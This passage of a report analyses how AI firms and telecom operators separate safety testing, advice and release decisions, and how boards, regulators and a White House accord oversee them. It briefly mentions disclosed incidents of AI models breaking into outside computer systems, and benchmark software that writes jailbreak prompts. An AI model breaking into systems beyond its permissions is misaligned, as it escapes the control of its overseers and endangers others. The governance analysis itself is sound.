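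Google also gives outsiders early access. The UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation firms Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode examined Gemini 3, and Google published a report explaining why it considered the model safe to deploy, but not what would have happened if an evaluator had objected. Google writes that outside scrutiny "validates that our models adhere to the safety practices" in its framework, as though scrutiny could only confirm compliance.

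The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, has an unusual connection to this work through the AGI Futures Council, where its directors sit with members of Google's senior management. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) The council advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks. Google doesn't describe it as reviewing individual launches. Directors on the council probably learn more about the technology than they would from a quarterly slide deck, but they learn it alongside the executives they are supposed to oversee. Google's description doesn't mention a separate way for a red team to reach them.

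### OpenAI

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly than Google does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, assigns the advisory role to a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company. The group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then judges the remaining risk. According to OpenAI's announcement of the framework, the group then recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

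In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that that committee oversees major model releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. Neither Microsoft nor Google describes such a power for its directors. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since September 2024, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is no longer a member, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Altman therefore has no vote when the committee considers delaying a launch.

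The same article points out that the framework doesn't identify the members of the Safety Advisory Group. As with Google's forum, membership matters because a "cross-functional" group of leaders could include people whose own products are waiting for its recommendation.

OpenAI's directors also work under an unusual restriction. When the company restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. This is an attempt to fix the directors' incentives, but it doesn't help if they never hear about a problem.

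In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which sets out how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union and has a section on who is responsible for managing risk. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). It is now harder to establish who does the testing. The steps from advisory group to leadership to board committee could stay the same, and the people further up could keep the same powers. But if the groups that took over the work also build models, testing is less separate from development than before.

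### Naver before 2026

Naver runs a search portal and has trained its own large language model, HyperCLOVA X. The company's current AI governance structure is easier to judge when compared with the one it replaced.

In January 2024 Naver set up a Future AI Center that reported directly to the chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon. Few safety units report so directly to the top of a company. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon* puts the staff under the Center's head, Ha Jung-woo, at about 100. The Center was responsible for both advancing Naver's AI technology and making it safer, and Ha also led the AI Innovation Center at the company's cloud business. If the two aims conflicted, Ha could therefore settle the matter without anyone else hearing of it.

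Naver's red team had a similar double role. In an August 2024 blog post, Naver (2024) said the team posed as attackers to provoke HyperCLOVA X into failures in 14 areas, including hate speech, violence, factual errors and copyright infringement. It also prepared the model against attacks with safety filters and better data, so it was partly testing its own work. Outsiders did some of the testing in April 2024, when participants in a public red-teaming challenge tried to get harmful answers out of language models in seven categories.

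The rules came in June 2024 with Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (2024), and they were fairly specific about when to stop. Naver aimed to evaluate its most capable systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold, with the amount of computing power as a rough indicator. For misuse, it sorted systems by purpose and by how badly they needed safeguards:

| | Little need for safeguards | Great need for safeguards |
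|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Open to authorised users only | Do not deploy |

Naver gave biochemical weapons as an example of a special purpose. The Future AI Center brought teams together to discuss risks, a risk management working group decided which issues to raise with the board, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decision. The working group therefore had a good deal of power, because it could keep issues from reaching the directors.

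### Naver's framework of July 2026

In March 2026 Naver created an AI Safety Center under its chief corporate responsibility officer. Naver abbreviates that title to CRO, which usually stands for chief risk officer, a different job. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, doesn't mention the Future AI Center. The copy of the 2024 framework now on Naver's website lists the AI Safety Center as its manager, so the new center has evidently taken over at least that framework.

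The framework's main change in substance is its shift from models to services. In 2024 a Naver service typically sent every request to one large model. A service may now combine several models, some from other companies, and the combination can be unsafe even if each model is safe alone. The framework therefore starts from who could be hurt and how. It pairs each of three groups (users, other members of society, and the businesses and others in what Naver calls the AI service ecosystem) with each of three things to protect (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). Naver has divided the resulting nine broad risk categories into 110 detailed items, according to 유 (2026), in *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은*.

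How much checking a Naver service gets depends on its category. Services in a "special domain", meaning the uses that South Korea's AI Basic Act treats as high-impact, that could do serious harm are assessed before launch and evaluated continually afterwards. Less harmful services in those domains, and general services with a broad scope, need safety measures before launch. General services with a narrow scope and a low expected impact also need measures suited to their context, but Naver then relies mostly on responding to problems once people are using them.

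Someone could reasonably class the phone company's billing chatbot as narrow and low-impact, or put it a level higher because it reads customers' accounts. Naver doesn't specify who decides. If the service team does, it can choose lighter checks for itself without breaking a rule.

A consultation process called CHEC 2.0 is meant to ensure that every service team applies all this, from planning until after launch. It grew out of an ethics consultation that Naver introduced in 2022. *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that Naver used CHEC 2.0 to check AI Tab, a service launched in June 2026, at every stage from design to launch. The AI Safety Center was about three months old by then. The article gives no findings from the checks, so it doesn't show whether they changed anything.

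Naver divides responsibility among three layers:

| Layer | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Teams that plan and run services or develop models | Apply the framework, following the AI Safety Center's guidance |
| 2. Management and support | The chief corporate responsibility officer with a risk management working group, and the AI Safety Center | Manage AI safety across the company, support and train the teams |
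| 3. Oversight and final decision | The board, through its risk management committee | Make the final decision on AI safety matters |

Naver's framework resembles the Three Lines Model, except that its third layer is the board instead of internal audit, which has no role in the framework. Nobody below the directors is therefore responsible for checking whether the AI Safety Center does its work well, so the directors would have to check for themselves or rely on the Center's own account.

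### How separate is the AI Safety Center?

Naver has improved its reporting lines for AI safety. In 2024 the people responsible for safety answered to someone who also led AI development. They now answer to the executive for corporate responsibility, who presumably has more to lose from a scandal than from a late launch. However, the chief executive no longer hears directly from the head of safety.

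Naver also writes that the Center "maintains its independence" while supporting the service teams, but doesn't explain how. The framework doesn't cover who sets the Center's budget, how Naver decides the pay of the Center's staff or who can remove its head. The auditors' standards specify these arrangements to protect the head of internal audit.

The weak point is that one office, the Center, is responsible for rule-setting, advice and examination. It manages the framework, trains and guides the service teams in applying its rules, and "examines and manages" AI safety from the model through to the finished service.

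Suppose the phone company's chatbot were a Naver service. During planning, someone at the Center advises the team that the account lookup is safe if callers must give the customer's date of birth, and the team builds it that way. Before launch, a colleague at the Center discovers that a daughter can get her late father's address because she knows his birthday. The colleague's report, which goes to the head of the Center, has to say that the Center's own advice was wrong. An honest person would still report the problem, but might word it more softly than if a stranger had given the advice.

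The merged design has the usual advantages of embedded testing and costs less than three separate offices. Naver could remove most of the difficulty without reorganising by having different people in the Center advise and examine, and by letting the examiners report directly to the board committee rather than through the advisers' boss. It could also ask the independent outside experts it already consults on safety evaluations and important decisions to examine the services on which the Center has advised most closely. The framework does not commit Naver to any of these steps.

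The framework doesn't mention a red team either. Naver commits to safety evaluations before and after launch, but it writes that "we" conduct them and "we" determine whether a service meets the standard. That "we" could mean the service team, the AI Safety Center or an outside contractor.

Naver gives its board the final decision on the AI safety matters that the framework covers, which on paper is more authority than Microsoft or Google gives its directors. Taken literally, the framework covers every AI service, but part-time directors can't approve each change to a shopping assistant. Someone below them must therefore release most services and choose the few that the board sees. In 2024 the working group made that choice. The group still exists, now alongside the corporate responsibility officer, but the 2026 framework doesn't describe its duties or give anyone below the board an explicit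 right to delay a launch.

Naver's 2024 framework was clearer about when a launch should not happen. It required staff to withhold some systems and not to deploy others at all. The 2026 version prescribes only assessment and continuing evaluation, even for the riskiest services, and its categories no longer include the risk of losing control of an AI system. This may be less of a retreat than it looks, because Naver wrote the first framework for powerful models and the second for everyday services, and it still publishes both. If both are in force, the 2024 rules would still apply to a dangerous model, but Naver should state that both are in force.

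### Kakao

Kakao, which runs the messaging service KakaoTalk, has separate bodies for advising on launches and approving them. Its AI safety leader, Kim Kyung-hoon, explained the process in a conference talk reported by 박 (2026) in *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도*. A unit called AI Safety considers the risks of a planned service and sends its opinion to the team building it, which then makes changes. Once the risk falls to an acceptable level, AI Safety reports to the company's central risk management body, and the service can launch when that body approves it.

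This means someone other than the adviser can say no. But if AI Safety reports only after it is satisfied, the approvers mostly see cases in which the advisers and the builders already agree. They would learn little about earlier disagreements, such as a risk that the builders persuaded the advisers to accept. Kakao could address this by sending the approvers AI Safety's original opinion along with its final one.

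A bigger limitation is that it is hard to put every service through the process, as Kim acknowledged. For services that don't go through it, Kakao relies on guidelines it distributes in advance, including a safety checklist and rules for developing generative AI services. The report of the talk doesn't cover how Kakao chooses which services get the full review.

Kakao is automating more of its testing. Staff used to put benchmark questions to each model and score the answers by hand. As models and services multiplied, the company built its own evaluation platform, and development teams use the results as a reference. Kakao also carries out joint evaluations with South Korea's AI Safety Institute. The article reports a talk to software developers, which may explain why it mentions neither a red team nor the board.

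### The five companies compared

"Not stated" in this table means that the company's descriptions of its testing and review don't give an answer.

| Company | Who tests | To whom testers report | Who decides on a release | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Product teams, a central AI Red Team, outside firms and institutes | Not stated | For the most capable models, executive officers or their delegates | A committee oversees policy and gets regular briefings |
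| Google | Teams for content, security and novel systems, plus outside evaluators | Not stated | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum for models, other reviews for applications | Some directors sit on an advisory council on AGI |
| OpenAI | Other groups have had the Preparedness team's duties since August 2026 | Unclear since that change | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | A committee oversees major releases and can delay them |
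| Naver | A red team in 2024; the 2026 framework names none | Not stated for testers; the AI Safety Center is under the corporate responsibility officer | The board has the last word, but who releases ordinary services is unclear | Makes final decisions on AI safety matters |
| Kakao | AI Safety reviews services; developers use a shared evaluation platform | Not stated | The central risk body, for services that go through full review | Not stated |

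The column on reporting lines is nearly empty, although it matters most to the case for separation. Publishing an organisation chart wouldn't reveal trade secrets or help anyone attack a model. Companies may leave this information out because readers rarely ask for it or because it is unflattering, but outsiders can't tell which.

Where the documents do describe how a safety unit works, units that test or review also tend to give advice. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI writes policy, guides teams and reviews sensitive cases. Naver's Center does much the same, and Kakao's unit comments on a service until it is satisfied. The reason is probably staffing more than any theory of governance. People who understand both the technology and its risks are scarce, and a company that has found some wants their help early. As a result, safety units often approve designs they helped to shape.

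At Microsoft and OpenAI, executives make the release decision, and Google's forum is part of the laboratory that builds the models. The Three Lines Model also leaves release decisions to management, but the managers who decide may also control what evidence they see. Microsoft's requirement that executives check whether a recommendation was made in good faith is the most direct attempt in these documents to address this problem, but it relies on executives to oversee their own part of the company.

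The boards have very different powers. Microsoft's directors receive information and give guidance, and some of Alphabet's directors give advice. OpenAI's committee can delay a release, and Naver's can in principle decide the matter. The power to delay is useful only before launch, so a committee that first hears about a high-severity finding at a quarterly briefing after launch cannot use it. The stronger a board's formal power is, the more its effect depends on who must report problems to the board and how quickly.

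The statistics companies publish mostly measure effort. Microsoft counts red-team operations and reviews, Google counts exercises, and Naver listed the areas it tested. In the earlier formula, found × reported × acted on, these disclosures relate only to the first term. They don't show how many serious findings the testers made, how many reached the people deciding on the release with their severity rating unchanged, or how many launches the company delayed to fix a problem. A company could publish those three numbers each year without describing any vulnerabilities.

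## How telecom operators organise AI oversight

Telecom operators buy most of their AI, often as part of network equipment from suppliers such as Nokia and Ericsson, whereas Naver and Kakao build much of the AI they oversee. Operators use AI to manage traffic, spot fraud and answer customers. Their safety staff can review each proposed use, ask the supplier for evidence and put conditions in the contract, but they can't work alongside the developers or retrain the model, because the developers usually work for another company.

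Operators that buy AI still face a conflict of interest, because the supplier tests a product it wants to sell and the department that ordered it wants to switch it on. Neither has much reason to look hard for faults that appear only once the product is connected to the operator's network and customer records. Suppliers also change products after the sale. An approval given in March does not cover an update that arrives in June unless the contract requires the supplier to announce updates and someone at the operator repeats the tests.

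### Network control, fraud detection and chatbots

An operator's AI systems can fail in very different ways. Kumar (2026), in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, gives the example of AI that predicts a surge in mobile data traffic and helps the operator move capacity to where people will need it. If that AI predicted a quiet evening in a district where a flood was about to start, and capacity was moved away, calls would fail across the district, including calls from people who have never knowingly used AI. Engineers might spend the first hour looking for a broken cable rather than checking the prediction.

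When the phone company's chatbot gave out the late father's address, it harmed one family and left a transcript. A red team could reproduce the failure on a test copy and try it twenty times with little effort. Engineers can't experiment like that on a live network, so they have to use a simulator, or let the AI recommend changes that people carry out, until they trust it. The failure can also happen without an attacker, so a team that only looks for attacks might never check for it.

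For network control, being able to take over from the AI matters at least as much as testing it before launch. Anil Kumar Lahoti, chair of the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), made this point at an industry event in September 2026. The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reports that he asked whether operators could quickly override a wrong decision and whether services would continue if a function that depends on AI became unavailable. Operators can ask both questions when they review a purchased system for release, even if the supplier won't explain how the model works.

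Fraud detection fails less visibly, by flagging honest customers. In an invented example, an operator has 50 million numbers, of which 50,000 belong to fraudsters. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore makes 47,500 correct flags and 49,950 wrong ones, so just over half of the flagged customers have done nothing wrong.

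Whether that is acceptable depends on what the operator does after flagging a caller. A warning on the recipient's screen does little damage, but disconnection can deprive someone of their livelihood. Earlier in 2026, TRAI proposed that callers could lose their connections after an operator's AI flagged them as spammers, even if no subscriber had complained. The proposal covered all of a violator's connections, including any they had not misused, according to PSU Watch's *TRAI proposes disconnecting pesky callers' services based on telcos' AI spam alerts* (2026). Under such a rule, whoever sets the detector's threshold has more power over customers than most people who approve chatbots.

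### KT

KT, one of South Korea's largest operators, has published more than most about how it oversees AI. In 2024 it set up a Responsible AI Center and appointed a chief responsible AI officer, Soonmin Bae. It was the first South Korean operator to do so, according to Digital Today. Unlike many operators, KT also trains its own language models, so it needs to oversee those as well as the AI it buys.

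Bae explained the process in *Advancing Responsible AI*, an interview from the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators. Each product must have a responsible-AI officer. The product goes through an impact assessment, a safety evaluation and then a review before deployment, and staff document every step. The Deployment Safety Board brings top executives into critical AI decisions.

Testing happens before the review, and senior people take part in the most important decisions. Bae does not say whether the product's officer runs the safety evaluation or only makes sure that someone else does. This matters because the officer comes from the product's own teams. An officer who runs the tests is an embedded tester, who knows the product well but also has loyalties to the teams behind it. Bae presents this closeness as a benefit because staff, who used to feel that responsible AI belonged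 to the central team, now discuss it every day.

The Deployment Safety Board consists of executives, not company directors. Bae doesn't mention what the directors hear about AI. KT also has an advisory committee of outside experts, but Digital Today doesn't mention it having any power over releases.

Bae also directs KT's AI Future Lab, according to the GSMA's biography. The head of Naver's old Future AI Center had a similar double role. A laboratory director understands the models and can probably get engineers to cooperate. But if the lab's work failed a safety evaluation, Bae would be on both sides of the dispute, and KT hasn't explained who would settle it.

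KT relies partly on contracts to oversee the AI it buys. Every partner that helps to develop or operate an AI model or service must sign a pledge to follow KT's responsible-AI principles. The pledge gives KT grounds for complaint if something goes wrong, but a supplier can sign it in good faith and still deliver a faulty system. Bae acknowledges that partners may not know they should put safety ahead of speed, so KT also trains them. KT checks open-source models against its standards before using them.

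KT's most detailed public work is on benchmarks. In June 2026 it released KSAFE-MM, a safety test it developed with Korea University for models that handle both images and text. Kim (2026), in *KT Unveils AI Safety Benchmark Reflecting Korean Culture*, reports that the test contains 14,135 samples. One part adapts common worldwide risks to a Korean setting. The other covers local issues that a test written in California would probably omit, such as fraud against tenants and the territorial dispute over the Dokdo islets.

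Software produces the samples in four steps. It collects sensitive topics from local communities, turns them into questions with templates, generates accompanying images, and writes jailbreak prompts. KT and its partners used the samples to test 12 models, including Google's Gemma and Naver's HyperCLOVA X. They also tried the method in Japanese to show that developers could make a local benchmark without local experts.

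KT expects companies to use KSAFE-MM for checks before launch and for red-teaming. It is better suited to the checks, because its thousands of ready-made attacks let an operator compare two suppliers' models in an afternoon. It can't replace a red team because its questions are fixed, and KT's public accounts don't describe a standing red team. The benchmark also tests what a model says to people, so it doesn't help operators assess AI that moves network capacity.

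### SK Telecom

SK Telecom, KT's rival, has concentrated on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. On 26 October 2026 it published an AI Governance Report with one set of management standards for its in-house agents, covering development, testing, operation and retirement, according to 박 (2026) in *SKT, AI에이전트도 통제...개발부터 폐기까지 관리 강화*.

It is sensible to regulate how AI agents are retired. An agent that reads billing records needs an account and a password, like an employee. If the team that made it moves on and nobody closes the account, the agent may keep working, or an intruder may find the unmonitored login. A release review can't prevent this, because the agent may have been safe at launch.

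SK Telecom's chief privacy officer also manages AI governance. One advantage is that the officer's main job is to protect customers' data rather than launch products. Another is that the privacy staff already review new services at the planning stage.

The drawback is that some AI failures have nothing to do with personal data. A system could send network capacity to the wrong district without leaking any personal data, and a privacy specialist may not know what to ask about it. SK Telecom says it checks for risks throughout the life of an AI service, so its reviews could cover more than privacy. But 박's account of the report doesn't cover who tests the agents, who can refuse to release one, or what the directors learn about them.

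In 2024 SK Telecom became the first South Korean operator to have its customer-facing AI services certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and in October 2026 it extended the certification to its management of in-house agents. Certification by an outside body is useful evidence that procedures exist, but weaker evidence about any one agent. The standard concerns how a company manages its AI, and a well-managed company can still release an agent with a serious flaw.

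Directors at the South Korean operators have a clearer role in privacy than in AI. In September 2026, after a series of data leaks in the industry, the chief executives of SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus issued a joint declaration with the country's privacy regulator. They promised that chief executives and boards would regularly check privacy protection (박, 2026, *통신 3사 CEO, 보안사고 예방 직접 챙긴다…"국민 신뢰 쌓을것*). KT added that its board would examine major privacy risks and investment plans directly, and that its privacy officer would be independent.

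This gives the board a way to learn about some AI problems. Directors who ask about leaks should hear about a chatbot that gives out addresses, and at SK Telecom the same executive is responsible for both subjects. The declaration provides no similar way for them to learn about an AI fault that cuts off a district's phones. They would presumably hear about the outage, but perhaps not about the near misses before it.

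### The GSMA's maturity roadmap

Operators in other countries have mostly expressed their commitments as principles. Deutsche Telekom's *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* set nine binding rules for how the company uses AI and develops AI products, under headings such as "Responsible", "Transparent" and "Secure". To judge the company's oversight, an outsider would also need to know who tests a system against the guidelines, who approves it and which breaches are reported to the board.

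The GSMA launched its Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap in September 2024 to move operators beyond principles. Nineteen operators, including Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica and Telstra, committed to using it, according to *The GSMA's AI maturity roadmap claims to guide telcos towards responsible adoption*. Mats Granryd, the association's director general, called telecoms "the first sector to commit to this approach" (TechAfrica News, 2024).

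The roadmap has four levels: Foundation, Evolving, Performing and Advanced. A company uses an online tool to rate itself on topics within five dimensions. The GSMA interview outlines what the dimensions cover and how KT rated itself on them.

| Dimension | KT's rating of itself |
|---|---|
| Vision | Advanced on ethical principles, executive leadership and regulatory alignment; Performing on risk strategy |
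| Operating model | Advanced in several areas; Performing in others, such as tools that help developers follow the rules |
| Technical controls | Strong on managing data and model risk; not yet Advanced on control and monitoring |
| Third-party ecosystem | Well developed, but the interview gives no level |
| Change management and communication | High on training and communication, but the interview gives no level |

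The GSMA describes KT as having moved from Performing to Advanced "in key areas". Companies use the GSMA's tool to assess themselves, and it is solely for internal use. Digital Today reported that the GSMA evaluated KT and that KT achieved the top grade, but KT rated itself, and it didn't rate itself Advanced in every area.

KT's lower ratings of itself are more informative. Bae said that to reach the top level on risk strategy, KT would have to show that its measures work in varied situations over time, which takes "proof of effectiveness, not just frameworks". KT fell short on control and monitoring because it can't yet automatically detect subtle problems as they happen. It could have hidden these weaknesses if it had only wanted a flattering result. KT was surest of its principles and leadership, and less sure that it could show its safeguards working.

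KT asked staff from several departments to do the rating, and their discussions led the company to make AI ethics training compulsory and to improve how it deals with partners. But the ratings can't show whether KT is safer than an operator that rates itself Performing, because the two may have judged themselves by different standards.

### India's draft rules

India may soon require operators to have structures like these. On 30 October 2026 TRAI (2026) released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom networks and services. They would apply to licensed operators. *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators* (Baburajan K, 2026) lists Jio, Airtel, Vodafone Idea and the state-owned BSNL among them. TRAI set a 27 November deadline for comments, and the draft gives no date for a final decision.

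EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) describes the main duties proposed for operators. Each operator would write an AI policy, have its board approve it, and review it at least once every financial year. The policy would classify AI systems as high, medium or low risk by their importance to the network and service, their financial and operational effects, and their potential effects on consumers. Before deploying or modifying a system, the operator would carry out validation, conformity and impact assessments. A designated officer would have to approve each system before use.

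Each operator would also set up an AI Governance and Safety Committee under a senior executive. Kumar reports that the board would approve the creation of this committee, which would review AI systems at least once a year, look for risks and make sure they are corrected. EconoTimes says the board's approval and the yearly review would apply to the policy instead. The two accounts are compatible, but reviewing every AI system at a national operator could take far more work than reviewing a policy.

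In either version a senior executive runs the committee, so it is part of management, not the board. Directors would approve either the policy or the committee at the start, but whether they later heard about a system that failed its assessment would depend on what the executive chose to tell them.

The designated officer may be the strongest part of the proposal. A named official would have the authority to decide on every system, which is more than Naver's framework offers for ordinary services. But that official could be the head of network operations, who has a budget to meet and has already paid for the system. Press accounts of the draft mention no rule against this, and no requirement that anyone independent carry out the assessments. If the final guidelines also lack such rules, an operator could comply by having the supplier test the product, the purchasing department read the results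 and the head of that department sign off.

TRAI would hold operators answerable for whatever goes wrong with the AI they use, including AI from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). That should give operators a reason to demand test results, advance notice of updates and the right to run their own attacks on the systems they buy. Large operators will probably get these terms, but a small one buying from a global equipment maker may have to accept the standard contract and carry the liability anyway.

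The risk classes leave as much room for judgement as Naver's categories do. Kumar suggests that AI managing network traffic could count as high-risk and a chatbot for routine queries as lower-risk. The chatbot may belong in a higher class once engineers connect it to customer accounts. The draft calls for new assessments when an operator modifies a system, so the operator would at least have a chance to move the chatbot up.

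### Incident reports and outcome data

No public figures seem to show whether any of these arrangements have reduced harm at an operator. The available figures measure effort or test performance. KT had trained more than 5,300 employees in AI ethics by August 2025. Its filter for harmful answers scored 97 on a Korean benchmark, using a measure that rewards catching harmful answers without raising false alarms. SK Telecom plans to spend 700 billion won on information security over five years, and KT plans to spend 2.2 trillion won on security and on modernising its computer systems. None of these figures measure how often an operator's AI cut off a service or flagged the wrong person for fraud, or how often a reviewer stopped it first.

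The Indian draft could produce better evidence. India's existing rules concentrate on cyberattacks and data breaches, so an AI system whose performance slowly declines can go unnoticed. Under TRAI's proposal, operators would record and investigate every AI incident and report the critical and high-severity ones. They would keep one database of incidents and another of complaints about harm from AI. If many customers complained about wrongful fraud flags and the incident database contained none, the mismatch would suggest that somebody had decided not to count those cases as incidents.

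TRAI has not yet defined the four severity levels or set reporting deadlines (Free Press Journal, *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*). Until it does, an operator could keep an incident from the regulator by calling it "moderate" instead of "high", much as the phone company's product manager did with the address finding. Researchers would also need common definitions and access to the databases to find out whether operators with separate testers have fewer serious incidents. Otherwise, an operator with honest testers could look worse than one that rarely records incidents.

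## What laws and pledges require and what companies commit to on paper

India's draft rules for telecom operators are among several recent government attempts to specify how companies should oversee their AI. Such rules can require separation, for example by barring the executive who runs product development from also monitoring its risks. They can also require only a named body, such as a safety committee, and let the company choose its members and whom they answer to. Separation costs the company more and is harder for a regulator to check than a named body, which can be found on an organisation chart.

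### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. The pledge came after developers disclosed a series of incidents in which their models had got into outside computer systems.

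The document is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. It consists of one page of text and one of signatures, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it. Each company is to have "four layers of controls and audits":

| Layer | What the company should have | Nearest role in the Three Lines Model |
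|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment; safeguards against models hacking into other systems | First line |
| Internal team | Staff who make sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Second line, or third if the team is independent of management |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independent assessments of whether the controls work | Outside the three lines |
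| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports on all this and make sure that problems get fixed | The board |

The accord does call for some separation. The outside auditor and the board committee must both be independent. The committee is also supposed to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. If the phone company had signed, the red teamer who got the late father's address out of the chatbot could have told the directors about it firsthand. But the company could also have met that requirement by having the red teamer's boss write a summary.

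The wording on the internal team is looser. Companies must "empower" it, but the accord doesn't specify whom it reports to, who sets its budget or whether its members may also write the controls they check. The team must also make sure that problems get fixed. It can do this by pressing engineers until they act, but if it designs a fix itself, it will be checking its own work at the next review.

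None of the four layers includes the authority to decide whether a product is released. A company could set up all four and still let the head of product approve every launch, with the board committee reading about it afterwards.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also leaves companies a lot of choice. The accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls are working, so an auditor who reviews records seems a better fit than an evaluator who tests one model. But Gomez and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that outside assessors at the leading developers had mostly done the evaluator's kind of work, and a company may extend an existing contract.

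### No penalty

The White House announced no way to enforce its safety accord with major AI developers, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

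The companies agreed only to meet regularly to work on safety standards and best practices. The accord doesn't give them the right to inspect one another, though Trump also predicted that they would be "policing each other". He argued for self-policing because frontier models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them; if so, the external auditors will have the same difficulty.

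Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks did not sign the accord, but he speaks for the administration that would have to propose anything stronger. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord leaves room for legislation, stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

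A public promise can have some effect even if there is no penalty for breaking it. Journalists can ask each company to name its auditor, and a plaintiff suing over an incident might quote the promise in court. Both uses require a promise specific enough to break, and the September text was mostly too vague for that.

### The first deadlines

The companies made it more specific on 3 December 2026, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out the dates from the White House statement:

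| What each company should have | By when |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A published plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum in-house standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A review of compliance by an independent board committee, if possible | 31 January 2027 |

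The board meeting is the only commitment worded as an aim. The companies "will aim to" hold it, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A company that hires its auditor on 31 December has a month until its directors are due to meet, but Gomez and colleagues allow six to eight weeks for even a rapid review. Most of these committees will therefore probably review compliance without an auditor's report, and they may do so on the day the minimum standards take effect. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

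The auditor's job may also have changed. In September it was to assess whether the controls work. In the December statement, the internal team and the auditor are there "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like watching the models themselves. An auditor who watches the models could miss a product manager lowering a severity rating, because the evidence for that is in emails and meeting notes.

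OpenAI already has a board committee that can delay a release, but four months after dissolving its Preparedness team, it has to form an internal team to monitor model safety. It could satisfy the accord by naming one of the groups that took over Preparedness's work, even if that group also builds models.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which began a 120-day window for settling how the government should handle the technology. The window closes on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the last deadline, so officials should know who missed a deadline before they decide whether to recommend anything binding. They discussed no new laws or rules at the October meeting, although the task force's leaders had warned companies that "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated.

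### The European Union, California and South Korea

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, those large enough to affect society as a whole. A developer can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, and giving the AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria.

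Commitment 8 of the Code covers who is responsible for what. A company can meet the commitment's main requirement by assigning four jobs. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company handles systemic risk. Executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those executives and must not also run research or product development. An internal audit function, or something equivalent, gives the board assurance about the rest.

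This is close to the Three Lines Model, and it calls for separating model building from risk monitoring. Commitment 8 also calls for incentives and enough independence for staff to assess risks without bias, so it covers pay as well as reporting lines. It doesn't address self-review, because the risk officer's staff may write the company's rules and then test against them. Companies may also satisfy the Code with a different structure if they can justify it.

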